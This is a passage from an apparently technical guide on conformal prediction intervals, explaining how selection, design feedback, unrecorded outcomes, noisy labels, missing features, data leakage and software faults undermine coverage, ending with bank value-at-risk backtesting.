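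### Acting on the cases that stand out

Suppose the clinic has 1,000 new patients and calls back the ten with the smallest predicted falls in blood pressure. True falls have a standard deviation of 5.6 mmHg across patients, and each prediction equals the true fall plus an independent error with the same standard deviation. The 90 per cent interval is again the prediction plus or minus 9.2 mmHg. About 90 per cent of the 1,000 intervals contain the true fall, but only about 38 per cent of the intervals for the ten patients called back do.

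A prediction can be very small because the patient responds poorly or because the error is strongly negative, and the smallest predictions usually have both causes. On average, the selected patients' blood pressure falls by 10.6 mmHg more than predicted, which is more than the half-width of the interval. The population hasn't changed, so coverage on a random test set would still be 90 per cent.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, measure it for confidence intervals. These are ranges for a fixed quantity, such as the average effect of a policy, not for a single new outcome. They simulated many candidates and kept the one with the highest estimate. When there was no real signal, so that luck alone decided the winner, the usual 90 per cent interval contained that candidate's true value only 0.85 per cent of the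 time. Coverage was 77.9 per cent with a medium signal and 88.8 per cent with a strong one.

A correction that works on average can still fail in the cases where it is most needed. In another simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, one candidate was truly better than the rest. Intervals widened to allow for the number of candidates had 98.3 per cent coverage overall, but only 81.1 per cent when a wrong candidate won. Someone who chose the wrong policy would also be too confident about its effect.

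Selection doesn't always lower coverage. If the model's errors had the same spread for everyone and were unrelated to its predictions, the ten patients would keep 90 per cent coverage. If the selected patients are harder to predict than average, coverage falls for the same reason as at the clinic's second site. On data from a screen for HIV drugs, Jin and Ren found that ordinary prediction sets covered too few of the compounds with the lowest predicted activity and too many of those with the highest. A different score reversed the pattern. They also cite an analysis by Jin and Candès in which more than 30 per cent of the sets that listed only "active" were wrong, although the nominal miss rate was 1 per cent.

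Jin and Ren correct for selection by calibrating each selected patient only on past patients who could have taken her place:

1. Apply the selection rule to the new patients.
2. Swap one selected patient with one calibration patient, and apply the rule again.
3. If the rule now selects the calibration patient, keep that patient's score.
4. Repeat this for every calibration patient, and set the interval width from the kept scores in the usual way.

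Given that the rule selects whoever is in the new patient's position, the new patient and the kept patients are interchangeable again, so the rank argument applies to them. The guarantee holds for any rule that doesn't depend on the order of the calibration data. When the clinic calls back the ten patients with the smallest predicted falls, the kept patients are those whose predicted falls are smaller than that of every new patient it didn't call back.

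In the example, the corrected half-width is about 16 mmHg. Most of that width is wasted, because nearly all the errors are in the same direction. Calibrating the two ends separately gives an interval from about 3.7 to 17.4 mmHg above the prediction, which is shorter than the original interval. But the correction needs a lot of data. Of 1,000 calibration patients, only about eleven would be selected, and about one time in three there would be fewer than the nine needed for a finite 90 per cent interval. Calibrating the two ends separately requires at least 19 selected patients.

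Some selection rules depend on past outcomes as well as features. For example, a hospital might trust a forecast only if its interval is short, and the interval's length depends partly on the calibration outcomes. The method must then try each possible outcome for the new patient, because the calibration patients it keeps can differ from one outcome to the next. Jin and Ren derive shortcuts for common rules. They tested one such rule on forecasts of intensive care stays, selecting patients whose intervals spanned at most five days. The original intervals covered too few of these patients. The corrected intervals reached the nominal level by being wider, which suggests that a short interval should be treated with caution as a sign of reliability.

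The method requires a selection rule that a computer can apply again after each swap, so it can't correct for a doctor's unrecorded impression of which patients look worrying.

### Inputs that the model proposes

In design, the model helps to create new cases rather than select from existing ones. A protein engineer measures the brightness of some protein sequences, trains a model on them, and uses it to propose new sequences that should be brighter. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls the resulting change in the mix of features feedback covariate shift. Unlike in ordinary covariate shift, the new mix depends on the training data. If one measurement had come out differently, the model would have proposed different sequences.

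Likelihood-ratio weighting assumes that the new mix is fixed in advance. Fannjiang and colleagues extend it by asking, for each training protein, how likely the procedure would have been to propose that protein if it had been the new one:

1. Give the designed protein a trial brightness y.
2. For each training protein, retrain the model on all the others plus the designed protein with brightness y.
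3. Weight the training protein by the probability that the design procedure, using the retrained model, would propose it, divided by its probability in the original sampling.
4. Include y in the interval if the designed protein's score is no larger than the weighted 90 per cent quantile of all the scores.

Engineers often know both probabilities, because they chose how to sample the original sequences and how to generate the new ones. Retraining can take a lot of computation. With 384 training proteins and the 111 trial values that Fannjiang and colleagues used, it would mean fitting more than 42,000 models, although a shortcut for ridge regression, a form of linear regression, reduces this to 385. Engineers with plenty of data can instead hold some proteins out of training and use them for calibration. The model then doesn't depend on the calibration data, so ordinary likelihood-ratio weights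 are enough.

The researchers tested the method on 8,192 fluorescent proteins of known brightness. They trained on 96 to 384 of them and sampled designs with a probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness), so a larger λ favours proteins predicted to be brighter. Over 2,000 trials per setting, coverage for blue fluorescence stayed close to 90 per cent and never exceeded 92.4 per cent. But with little training data and a large λ, many intervals spanned the whole range of brightness in the data. In a second experiment, on proteins from the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, more than 17 per cent of designs had infinite intervals at the most aggressive setting.

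Such intervals still help in choosing how far to push the search. For red fluorescence, predicted brightness kept rising with λ, but above λ = 2 the interval became less likely to lie entirely above the brightness of a known parent protein. The higher predictions were therefore no longer a reason to choose a larger λ.

Engineers usually repeat the process, adding the new measurements to the training data before the next round. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extends the weights to many rounds and proves that conformal prediction can in principle work for any joint distribution with a probability density. The general calculation is impractical because it requires knowing that density and going through every possible order of the data. A practical version is possible when the algorithm's own choices are the only cause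 of the shift, because the probabilities of those choices are known.

### The best design according to the model

In those experiments, the procedure draws designs at random from a spread-out distribution. Many engineers instead want a single design, such as the cheapest one that meets a safety requirement. If the exact check is slow, they replace it with a learned approximation, called a surrogate, and add a conformal margin to its value. The margin covers a design if the true value is no larger than the surrogate's value plus the margin. An accepted design that the margin covers is therefore safe.

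Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, prove that coverage can be exact for random designs while the designs an optimiser returns fail at any rate from 0 to 1. Their construction uses points (u, v) in a square, which we can read as two loads on a beam, each between 0 and 1 tonne. The beam fails if the loads total more than 1 tonne. The surrogate omits u and estimates the total as v, so its error is u.

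Over random designs, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A margin of about 0.9 tonnes therefore covers 90 per cent of them. With this margin, the optimiser accepts a design only if v + 0.9 is at most 1, which means that v is at most 0.1. Suppose every job pays for carrying v, while u earns money in some jobs and costs money in others. The most profitable accepted designs are:

| Nominal coverage | Margin | If u earns money | If u costs money |
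|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0.90 | u = 1, v = 0.1: total 1.1, fails | u = 0, v = 0.1: total 0.1, safe |
| 99 per cent | 0.99 | u = 1, v = 0.01: total 1.01, fails | u = 0, v = 0.01: total 0.01, safe |

The failure rate is the share of jobs in which u earns money, and that share can be anything. Raising the nominal level doesn't change it, because the optimiser always moves into the strip that the margin leaves uncovered, however narrow. A surrogate that estimates the total as v + 0.5, which is right on average, leads to the same failures, so the original surrogate's systematic underestimate isn't the cause.

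Likelihood-ratio weights can't correct this, because the optimiser returns only two designs in each row of the table, and a random design practically never lands exactly on either. Thind and colleagues show that this is typical. When the learned requirement stops the optimiser from going further, the returned design lies exactly on the boundary of the accepted region. Random designs almost surely never fall on that boundary, so the likelihood ratio does not exist. In their tests on two simulated chemical plants, 64 and 70 per cent of the returned designs lay on the boundary.

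The theorem shows that such failures are possible but not that they are common, so the researchers also ran experiments. In one of them, the margin covered between 89 and 94 per cent of random inputs but hardly changed the number of unsafe answers:

| Simulated system | Unsafe answers without a margin | Unsafe answers with the 90 per cent margin |
|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 48.8 per cent | 48.5 per cent |
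| Williams–Otto chemical plant | 36.6 per cent | 35.2 per cent |
| Hanoi water network | 50.7 per cent | 48.5 per cent |

A second experiment measured coverage at the returned designs in 30 runs, again with a nominal level of 90 per cent. Coverage of random inputs was between 89.5 and 99.0 per cent. Coverage of the returned designs was below 90 per cent in 26 runs. In the worst run it was 17 per cent, although the margin in that configuration covered at least 95 per cent of random inputs.

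To check whether the surrogates were simply poor near the boundary, Thind and colleagues compared the returned designs with random designs that were equally close to it but that the optimiser hadn't chosen. In almost every run, the returned designs had lower coverage, by 12 to 70 percentage points. The researchers also added a penalty that pulled the optimiser towards a safe point inside the accepted region. With a strong enough penalty, coverage rose to 100 per cent in 28 of the 30 runs. Both results suggest that the optimiser's choice caused the low coverage.

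A stricter nominal level improved coverage but produced worse designs. With a 99 per cent margin on the methane reactor, one type of surrogate covered all its returned designs, but their objective values were 20 to 26 per cent worse than with a 90 per cent margin. The other type, a neural network, still fell 3 to 23 percentage points short of its target.

As a remedy, Thind and colleagues propose selected-risk calibration, which tests the designs that the search returns. The engineer solves a sample of typical problems with several candidate margins, checks each design with the exact simulator, and keeps the margin that gives the fewest unsafe designs at a given cost. The engineer then fixes this margin, solves 300 new problems, and counts the unsafe designs. This is the binomial check from the section on test data, applied to returned designs instead of random ones. To certify with 95 per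 cent confidence that all 40 margins in their study had failure rates of at most 12 per cent, they allowed each margin at most 19 failures in 300.

On fresh problems, the 22 certified margins that were rechecked failed at most 5 per cent of the time, while the eight rejected ones failed 13 to 20 per cent of the time. Compared with an existing conformal method at the same cost, a more flexible correction, fitted to the errors at returned designs, reduced unsafe answers from 33 to 7 per cent for the reactor and from 44 to 10 per cent for the water network. Some simpler methods did slightly better on the water network.

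The certificate covers one solver and one mixture of problems. In these experiments, the problems came from five families in equal numbers, so a certified margin could still fail often in one family. The method also needs an exact check that is practical to run on a sample of answers. Choosing and certifying a margin took 1,800 simulator runs at each target cost.

### Outcomes that nobody records

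A decision can also determine which outcomes reach the calibration data. Suppose a bank forecasts how much of a loan each of 1,000 applicants would repay. Half of them have a steady income and half an irregular one, and the bank lends to 95 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second:

| Income | Applicants | Loans | Loans with repayment inside the interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
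| Steady | 500 | 475 | 439 | 92.4 per cent |
| Irregular | 500 | 25 | 11 | 44 per cent |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 450 | 90 per cent |

If the bank had lent to everybody and coverage in each group had stayed the same, the intervals would have contained 682 of the 1,000 repayments, or 68 per cent. This is the counterfactual coverage of the action "lend", meaning the share of all cases in which the interval would contain the outcome if the bank always lent. The same problem arises when doctors choose between two drugs, because nobody observes how a patient would have responded to the drug she didn't take.

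The ordinary checks pass because they all use only accepted applicants. A random split of the loan records puts the same mixture of borrowers in the calibration and test sets. If the bank keeps its lending rule, next year's loans will also show 90 per cent coverage, and a classifier that compares new borrowers with old ones will find no shift. A table of coverage by income would show the 44 per cent, but that figure comes from only 25 loans, and its confidence interval runs from 24 to 65 per cent. If the bank refused everyone with an irregular income, the table would have no row for them.

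*Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that keep recalibrating on the outcomes of their own decisions. For each new case, the system computes an interval for every possible action, takes one action and records only its result. The paper tests adaptive conformal inference, which guarantees long-run coverage of the recorded outcomes even when the system's own choices shape the sequence of cases. But in a simulation where the least likely action had only a 0.1 per cent chance of being taken, nominal 90 per cent intervals for the worst-covered action would have contained about 42 per cent of its outcomes.

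Rarity alone doesn't explain the gap. Qiao and colleagues ran another simulation with five actions. The system chose three of them according to the features of the case and the other two at random. Coverage of recorded outcomes was exactly 90 per cent.

| Actions | Share of cases | Distance of counterfactual coverage from 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| First, chosen by features | 50 per cent | 18.6 points |
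| Second and third, chosen by features | 20 per cent each | about 22 points each |
| Fourth and fifth, chosen at random | 5 per cent each | less than 1 point each |

The random actions did well because their few recorded cases were a fair sample of all cases. Even the most common action did badly, because the system had chosen it for cases where it tended to work well.

### Weighting by the chance of being recorded

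If the system records the probability of each choice, called the propensity, it can correct for its choices by weighting. Inverse-propensity weighting divides each recorded miss by the probability of the action taken. For action a in case t, the weighted miss is

Zₜ(a) = 1{a was taken} × 1{the interval missed} / πₜ(a),

where πₜ(a) is the propensity. An action with a propensity of 5 per cent produces a result one time in 20, and each of its misses then counts as 20. On average the two effects cancel, so Zₜ(a) is right on average for the miss rate over all cases. Qiao and colleagues use it in place of the ordinary miss when adjusting the intervals for each action.

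At the bank, each of the 36 misses among steady earners counts as 1/0.95 misses, and each of the 14 among irregular earners counts as 20. The total is 318 misses in 1,000, which gives the correct coverage of 68 per cent. But one more or one fewer miss among the 25 irregular earners would change the estimate by two percentage points.

The method fails if a propensity is zero. If the bank never lends to anyone with an irregular income, there are no outcomes to weight, and counterfactual coverage could be anything from 46 to 96 per cent. The bank therefore has to make some loans at random that it would otherwise refuse, and these may lose money. Qiao and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulation with ten actions:

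| Smallest propensity | Coverage gap, doubly robust method | Extra loss per case from exploring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 22.6 points | 0.04 |
| 1 per cent | 9.9 points | 0.20 |
| 5 per cent | 2.0 points | 0.91 |

The gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the product of the number of cases and the smallest propensity. With 20,000 cases and a smallest propensity of 1 per cent, that product is only 200. No method that keeps its intervals informative can improve on this rate in the worst case, except by a constant factor.

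The method in the table is "doubly robust" because it adds a model of the misses to the weights. Its remaining bias is proportional to the error in the miss model times the error in the propensities, so it is small if either is accurate. In one test with badly wrong propensities, the gap for simple weighting rose from about 2 points to 25, as large as with no weighting, while the doubly robust gap was 3 points. Both methods assume that the records include everything that influenced the choice. If loan officers approved the few irregular earners because of a good impression in the interview, those borrowers may not represent the ones they refused, and neither method corrects for that.

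Qiao and colleagues also made the system prefer actions with a low predicted loss and a short interval, so that the intervals influenced the choice. When all outcomes were equally noisy, standard adaptive intervals had a gap of less than one point, slightly better than with weighting. When the noise differed between actions, their gap was 29 points, compared with 3 to 4 with weighting. So feedback from predictions to decisions does not always reduce coverage.

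The large gaps all come from simulations designed to produce them. On two tasks built from an online shop's recommendation records and one built from share prices, the standard method was only about 2 points off, and weighting made little difference.

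## When the calibration data or the software is faulty

A bank has no outcomes for the applicants it refuses. Even a clinic that has an outcome for every patient may get misleading intervals, because the coverage guarantee applies to the recorded outcome, not the true one. If a nurse writes down the wrong blood pressure, the interval counts as correct when it contains the wrong figure.

Faulty calibration data can raise coverage of the true outcome or lower it. Suppose the model's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 5.6 mmHg, which gives the usual half-width of 9.2 mmHg:

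| Fault in the calibration data | Standard deviation of calibration errors | Half-width | Coverage of the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 mmHg | 9.2 mmHg | 90 per cent |
| Independent measurement error of half that size (2.8 mmHg) | 6.3 mmHg | 10.3 mmHg | 93 per cent |
| Only easy patients, whose errors have 0.8 times the usual spread | 4.5 mmHg | 7.4 mmHg | 81 per cent |

Measurement error adds to the spread of the calibration errors, so the intervals come out wider than the true outcomes require. Calibrating on patients who are easy to predict makes the intervals too narrow for patients who are harder to predict. This can happen even if every figure in the charts is correct. If the clinic chose the calibration patients because their records were tidy, its other patients may be harder to predict.

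A test on more records of the same kind would show 90 per cent coverage in all three rows. To detect measurement error, the clinic can measure a random sample of test patients again with a better instrument and count how many new readings fall inside the intervals. To detect a calibration sample that was too easy, it can test the intervals on a random sample of everyone it treats. A sample of about 110 patients would be enough to detect the drop to 81 per cent four times in five.

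### Wrong outcomes

Suppose a share ε of the recorded outcomes is wrong. Among those cases, let T be the share whose interval contains the true outcome and W the share whose interval contains the wrong one. If the intervals cover 90 per cent of recorded outcomes, then

coverage of true outcomes = 90 per cent + ε × (T − W).

Coverage can therefore change by at most ε in either direction, and it falls only if the intervals contain the wrong outcomes more often than the true ones.

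Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, argue that coverage usually rises when the calibration labels are noisy. They used 10,000 photographs, each labelled by about 50 people, and treated the majority vote as the truth. They calibrated on one person's label per photograph, which differed from the majority vote about 5 per cent of the time. The 90 per cent prediction sets contained the majority label about 93 per cent of the time. A random mistake usually produces a label to which the model gives a low probability, so W is small.

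Einbinder and colleagues also found three kinds of data error that lower coverage in simulations. One is labelling a rare class as the most common one, as might happen when doctors overlook a rare abnormality. The researchers trained the model on the same faulty labels, so it probably learned to repeat the mistake, and its prediction sets contained the wrong label more often than the true one. Another is shifting every outcome towards the average, which makes the model's errors on the calibration data too small.

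The third is an error that always goes in the same direction, and its effect depends on whether the training data contain it. Suppose the clinic's device exaggerates every fall in blood pressure by 5 mmHg. A model trained on its readings learns the exaggeration, the calibration errors look normal, and coverage of true falls drops to 77 per cent, as it did with the new formulation of the drug. If the training readings were accurate and only the calibration readings are wrong, the extra 5 mmHg appears in the calibration errors, so the half-width grows to 12.2 mmHg and coverage rises to 97 per cent. In the simulations, this kind of error also stopped causing undercoverage once the model had clean training data.

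Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination*, study calibration samples in which a share ε of cases is foreign, meaning that they come from a different population. Apart from the usual 1/(n + 1), coverage of ordinary cases changes by at most ε times the largest gap between the two populations' cumulative score distributions. Ordinary cases keep at least 90 per cent coverage if the foreign cases have larger scores, but coverage can fall if the foreign cases have smaller scores, as with the easy patients. In a simulation with 20 per cent foreign cases, coverage rose above 90 per cent at about the point where the foreign cases' errors became as widely spread as those of ordinary cases.

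The same paper also tests the effect of random labels. With five classes and a 20 per cent chance of replacing each label by a random one, standard 90 per cent sets covered between 95.1 and 98.9 per cent of true labels. The sets with the highest coverage contained 2.7 of the five labels on average, so they include a random label 54 per cent of the time. For these sets, the formula gives a coverage of 90 + 0.2 × (98.9 − 54), or 99 per cent.

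With mislabelled calibration data, average coverage can rise while coverage of one class falls. Sesia, Wang and Tong (2024), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, study calibration with a separate threshold for each class and show that coverage of a class differs from the nominal level by a "coverage inflation factor", which can be positive or negative. This factor is the share of the class's true members with scores below the threshold, minus the same share among cases recorded as members. It is positive or zero if mislabelling depends only on the true class and the classifier tends to give a class better scores for its true members than for other cases.

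The first condition fails if doctors diagnose a disease only in the 80 per cent of patients with obvious signs and record the others as healthy. A threshold that covers 90 per cent of the recorded cases might cover only 30 per cent of patients with subtle signs. Coverage of the disease would then be 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 per cent. Sesia and colleagues' correction estimates the mislabelling rates by comparing a small clean sample with a large faulty one. In their simulations, it produced smaller sets that still reached the target coverage. But it relies on the same condition, so it wouldn't help these patients.

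Recalibrating after every outcome doesn't remove the problem, because the recorded outcomes are still wrong. Xi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction*, analyse adaptive conformal inference when a share ε of labels is replaced by random ones from K classes. In the long run, coverage of the true labels exceeds the target by

ε/(1 − ε) × (1 − α − average set size/K).

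This is the formula for T and W again, with W equal to the average set size divided by K. The result is negative only if the sets contain, on average, more than 90 per cent of all classes, which requires a very poor model.

The extra coverage can make prediction sets much larger. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a noise rate of 15 per cent raised coverage by 8.4 percentage points and the average set to 171 labels. The sets would probably have kept growing, because the 85 per cent of labels that are reliable can't provide 90 per cent coverage alone. To reach that level, the sets must also contain a third of the random labels, which takes about 333 labels per set. Xi and colleagues subtract the expected effect of the random labels from each update. This reduced the gap from the target coverage to 0.2 points and the average set to 13 labels, but it requires knowing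 the noise rate.

The same check applies to all these faults. An expert or a panel relabels a random sample of test cases without seeing the prediction sets, and the auditor measures coverage of the new labels separately for each true class. Rechecking only the cases recorded as diseased would miss diseased patients whom the doctors recorded as healthy.

### Missing features

Most models need a value for every feature, so clinics fill gaps with plausible values such as the average, which is called imputation. Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023) prove in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* that intervals keep their overall coverage after imputation if the method treats calibration cases and new cases alike, which leaves the cases exchangeable. This holds whatever the reason for the gaps.

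Coverage can still be too low for patients with a missing feature value, because their outcomes are harder to predict. Suppose outcomes vary around the best possible prediction with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg, and a missing symptom score adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. Patients with a score need a half-width of 8.2 mmHg, and patients without one need 11.6 mmHg. If one patient in five has no score and everyone gets the same half-width, it is about 9 mmHg, which gives 93 per cent coverage for patients with a score and 79 per cent for those without.

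Telling the model which values are missing helps, but may not be enough. Zaffran and colleagues gave calibrated quantile regression this information in a simulation with ten features, each missing a fifth of the time. Ten features can form 1,023 patterns with at least one feature present, and coverage for the worst pattern stayed below 90 per cent even with large samples. Calibrating separately for each pattern would require at least nine cases of each, and many patterns hardly ever occur.

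Their remedy is to give the calibration patients the same gaps as the new patient:

1. Keep the calibration patients who have every feature that the new patient has.
2. Delete from their records any feature that she lacks.
3. Impute the gaps, compute the scores and set the width in the usual way.

This method guarantees 90 per cent coverage for each pattern of gaps, but it may leave few cases to use. For a patient with a complete record, only about 107 of 1,000 calibration patients in the simulated population would qualify. A second version skips the first step and so keeps everyone, including patients with more gaps than the new patient. It also assumes that extra gaps make outcomes harder to predict.

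Both versions assume that values go missing completely at random, for example because a device fails. That assumption is wrong if doctors order a test only when they are worried, because deleting the result from a sick patient's record doesn't make her resemble a patient whose doctor saw no need for the test. In the GOSSIS hospital records, coverage was poor for patients with few missing values, so patients with many missing values aren't always the ones with poor coverage.

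Later methods drop the assumption, with some limitations. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) adds weights to correct for the reason values are missing, but the result depends on how well those weights can be estimated. *Beyond Imputation* (Fan, Vo and colleagues, 2026) fits a threshold that depends on which values are missing, instead of imputing them. One version guarantees coverage among all patients who lack a given feature. Another guarantees it among patients who share the same full pattern of missing values, if that pattern occurs in the calibration data; for other patterns, the guarantee is only approximate.

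To find the failure, the clinic can tabulate coverage by whether each important feature is present. Ten features require ten comparisons, not 1,023.

### Repeated patients, duplicates and leakage

A patient who visits four times contributes four similar scores. Including all four in the calibration data hardly changes average coverage for new patients, but it makes coverage vary more between calibration samples. In the extreme case where each of 50 patients has four identical scores, the standard deviation of coverage between samples is about 4.1 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for 200 different patients. Counting patients as well as visits shows whether the calibration data contain such repeats.

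The problem is worse if some of a patient's visits are in the training data and others are in the calibration data. Suppose half of the variance in the model's errors comes from lasting differences between patients, and the model has learned these differences for every patient in the training data. Its errors on those patients' later visits are then smaller than its errors on new patients by a factor of √2, and intervals calibrated on those visits cover only about 76 per cent of outcomes for new patients. A random split by visit would hide this, because the test visits also come from patients in the training data. Splitting the data by patient before training reveals it. Near-duplicates, such as two scans from one examination, also need to be kept together when the data are split.

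Leakage means that information about the calibration cases has reached the model. It is hard to rule out for large models trained on much of the internet. *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformalized Generative Models* (2025) derives a worst-case bound and concludes that a small leaked share does limited harm. The arithmetic is simple if the model reproduces the leaked cases perfectly, so that the intervals always cover them. With a leaked share ε, coverage of new cases is (0.9 − ε)/(1 − ε):

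| Share of calibration cases that leaked | Coverage of new cases |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 89.5 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 87.5 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 80 per cent |

Manokhin (2026), in *pyconformal*, measured a subtler leak in crepes, a software package for conformal prediction. Some methods divide each calibration error by the case's difficulty, which they estimate from the errors of similar cases. One recipe in the package's notebook counted each calibration case as its own neighbour. A case with an error of 20 among neighbours with errors of 4 should have a difficulty of 4 and a score of 5. If it is one of its own five neighbours, its difficulty rises to 7.2 and its score falls to 2.8. This doesn't happen for new cases, because their errors are unknown. Coverage was 83.6 per cent with five neighbours and 88.1 per cent with the default of 25. Recomputing the difficulties without counting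 each case as its own neighbour reveals the fault.

Reusing calibration data doesn't always lower coverage below the target. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) reports an experiment that used the calibration data to decide when to stop training, and coverage still exceeded the target. Choosing a stopping point adapts a model to the data far less than training on them does. The method may also have covered more than the target even without the reuse.

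Someone can also misuse the calibration data without changing the model. *Replicable Conformal Prediction* (2026) considers a company that draws M calibration sets and keeps the most favourable one. Coverage falls by an amount roughly proportional to √(log M) times the standard deviation of coverage. With 1,000 cases per set, keeping the narrowest intervals from 20 draws would lower expected coverage to about 88 per cent. An auditor can detect this by testing the final intervals on cases the company has never seen.

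### Faults in the software

In November 2026, Manokhin audited 13 Python and R packages and found about 30 faults. Fifteen lowered coverage or broke a related guarantee without raising an error or warning. The tests mostly used simulated, independent cases with a fixed model, so any shortfall had to come from the conformal step. For six packages, Manokhin also compared the interval width with the exact rule at 1,240 combinations of sample size and nominal level.

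Manokhin also wrote a competing package, which the same paper presents. But the paper comes with short scripts that reproduce the main faults using only the package concerned, so others can check them. The basic split conformal routines of the four main libraries, MAPIE, crepes, PUNCC and TorchCP, met their level in every coverage test. The faults were in options, newer modules and forecasting methods. These are some of the most serious, all at a 90 per cent target:

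| Package and version | Fault | Coverage | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| statsforecast 2.1.1 and mlforecast 1.1.0 | By default, compute intervals from two past errors | 63 to 65 per cent | Request an interval with eight calibration errors. A finite one is wrong. |
| TorchCP 1.2.1, CQR-R | Leaves the quantile-regression interval almost uncorrected | 57.6 per cent | Compare the intervals before and after calibration. |
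| TorchCP 1.2.1, SAPS without randomisation | Scores the likeliest class differently in calibration and prediction | 36 per cent with a model that is right 82 per cent of the time | Score the same cases by both routes. |
| PUNCC 0.9.3, APS and RAPS | Allow no more labels in a set than there are cases in the request | 45 per cent for one case at a time | Request the same case alone and in a batch. |
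| conformal-tights 0.5.0 | Skips the conformal step below 1,414 training cases | 80.6 per cent with 300 cases | Test with as few cases as the application has. |
| crepes 0.9.1, group-wise intervals | Returns the interval from 0 to 0 for a group absent from the calibration data | Practically zero for such cases | Request an interval for an unknown group. |
| MAPIE 1.6.0, adaptive conformal inference | Keeps the adjustable miss rate between 0 and 1 | 67 to 86 per cent on three drifting sequences | Test on drifting data. |

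The forecasting fault has two parts. With two past errors, even an interval set by the larger one covers a new error only two thirds of the time. The packages also use an ordinary 90th percentile, which interpolates between errors, instead of the error in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ when they are sorted from smallest to largest. Coverage is then about (1 + 0.9(n − 1))/(n + 1), which is 83 per cent for ten errors and 88 per cent for 50. The shortfall shrinks as n grows, so a test with thousands of calibration cases would miss the fault.

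The problem also appears in real data. For daily births in the United States, the flow of a Canadian river and electricity demand in Australia, statsforecast's default intervals covered between 61 and 66 per cent of outcomes. Using the correct rank and all the past errors known at the time, with the same point forecasts, raised coverage to about 91 per cent. For births, the median interval became more than twice as wide.

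The fault in MAPIE's version of adaptive conformal inference does not show on ordinary data. The method's guarantee depends on letting the adjustable miss rate fall below zero. With the usual step size, a miss when the rate is 0.002 should lower it to −0.0025, which makes the next several intervals infinite. MAPIE stops it at zero, so the next hit makes it positive again, and a finite interval can soon miss. On independent data the observed miss rate was 10.1 per cent, almost exactly on target. On one of the drifting sequences it was 33.4 per cent, although the theorem's upper limit was 10.6 per cent.

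Other settings keep the guarantee but return larger sets than necessary. In a test with ten classes, MAPIE's default APS and RAPS sets covered 97.5 and 96.9 per cent, and were about 20 per cent larger than versions that use a small random element to match the target coverage exactly. A TorchCP method that calibrates similar classes together returned every label for classes it couldn't group, so its sets averaged 34.3 labels, compared with 6.0 for the plain method. A coverage check alone would miss this problem, but comparing the average set size with that of a basic method reveals it.

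These findings apply to the named versions, which were the latest available from 20 to 25 November 2026. Later releases may have fixed the faults. The audit did not cover some modules. A clinic can repeat the basic test on its own installation by simulating independent outcomes with the options, calibration size and number of cases per request that it uses in practice. With 4,000 fresh calibration samples and one new case for each, the standard error of the measured coverage is about half a percentage point.

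## Records of prediction intervals in live use

Simulated outcomes can reveal a software fault in an afternoon. Measuring how often intervals contain the outcome in practice takes longer, because someone has to issue the intervals, wait for the outcomes and record the results. Banks have done this every trading day for decades, and epidemic forecasters have done it every week since 2020, though most of their intervals don't come from conformal prediction. These records include real shifts in the population, and nobody can choose the test cases after seeing the outcomes. However, a record may show clearly that coverage fell without showing why.

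### A bank's 99 per cent interval

Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that a bank's trading positions are expected to exceed on only one day in a hundred. It is the endpoint of a one-sided 99 per cent prediction interval for the next day's result. If VaR is $10 million, the interval contains every profit and every loss up to $10 million. A loss of $12 million is a miss, which banks call an exception.

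Most large banks compute VaR by historical simulation, a close relative of split conformal prediction. The bank works out what its current positions would have gained or lost on each of the past several hundred days, sorts the losses, and takes one of the largest as VaR. For 99 per cent coverage with 500 past days, the split conformal rule would pick the fifth largest. In both methods, the coverage depends on tomorrow being exchangeable with the past days.

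Regulators check VaR by counting exceptions. The Basel Committee sets international banking standards, which each country then puts into its own law. In the current version of its rule, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, a bank counts exceptions over the last 250 trading days, about a year. A correct model would have 2.5 on average. The count places the bank in one of three zones, and the zone affects a multiplier in the formula for the capital it must hold. The last three columns below give the chance of landing in each zone for three values of true coverage, if exceptions are independent:

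| Zone | Exceptions | Multiplier | True coverage 99 per cent | 98 per cent | 97 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89 per cent | 44 per cent | 13 per cent |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 11 per cent | 53 per cent | 65 per cent |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03 per cent | 3 per cent | 22 per cent |

A red result is therefore strong evidence against a model. A green result is only weak support, because a model with twice the stated number of exceptions still lands in the green zone in 44 years out of 100.

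The bank keeps two counts of exceptions, one for its actual losses and one for the losses it would have made by holding the previous evening's positions unchanged, and the larger count applies. A day with missing data counts as an exception. The limit is looser for an individual trading desk, which loses the right to use its own model after more than 12 exceptions at the 99 per cent level or more than 30 at the 97.5 per cent level in a year.

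### Testing the average and testing for clusters

Kupiec's test, from 1995, asks whether the number of exceptions fits the nominal level. It compares how probable the record is under the nominal miss rate p with how probable it is under the observed rate. For x exceptions in n days, the statistic is

−2 ln { [(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ pˣ] / [(1 − x/n)ⁿ⁻ˣ (x/n)ˣ] }.

If the model is correct, the test statistic exceeds 3.84 about one time in twenty. With p = 0.01 and 250 days, a bank passes if it has one to six exceptions. A bank with no exceptions fails because its VaR is probably too high, although the Basel rule puts it in the green zone.

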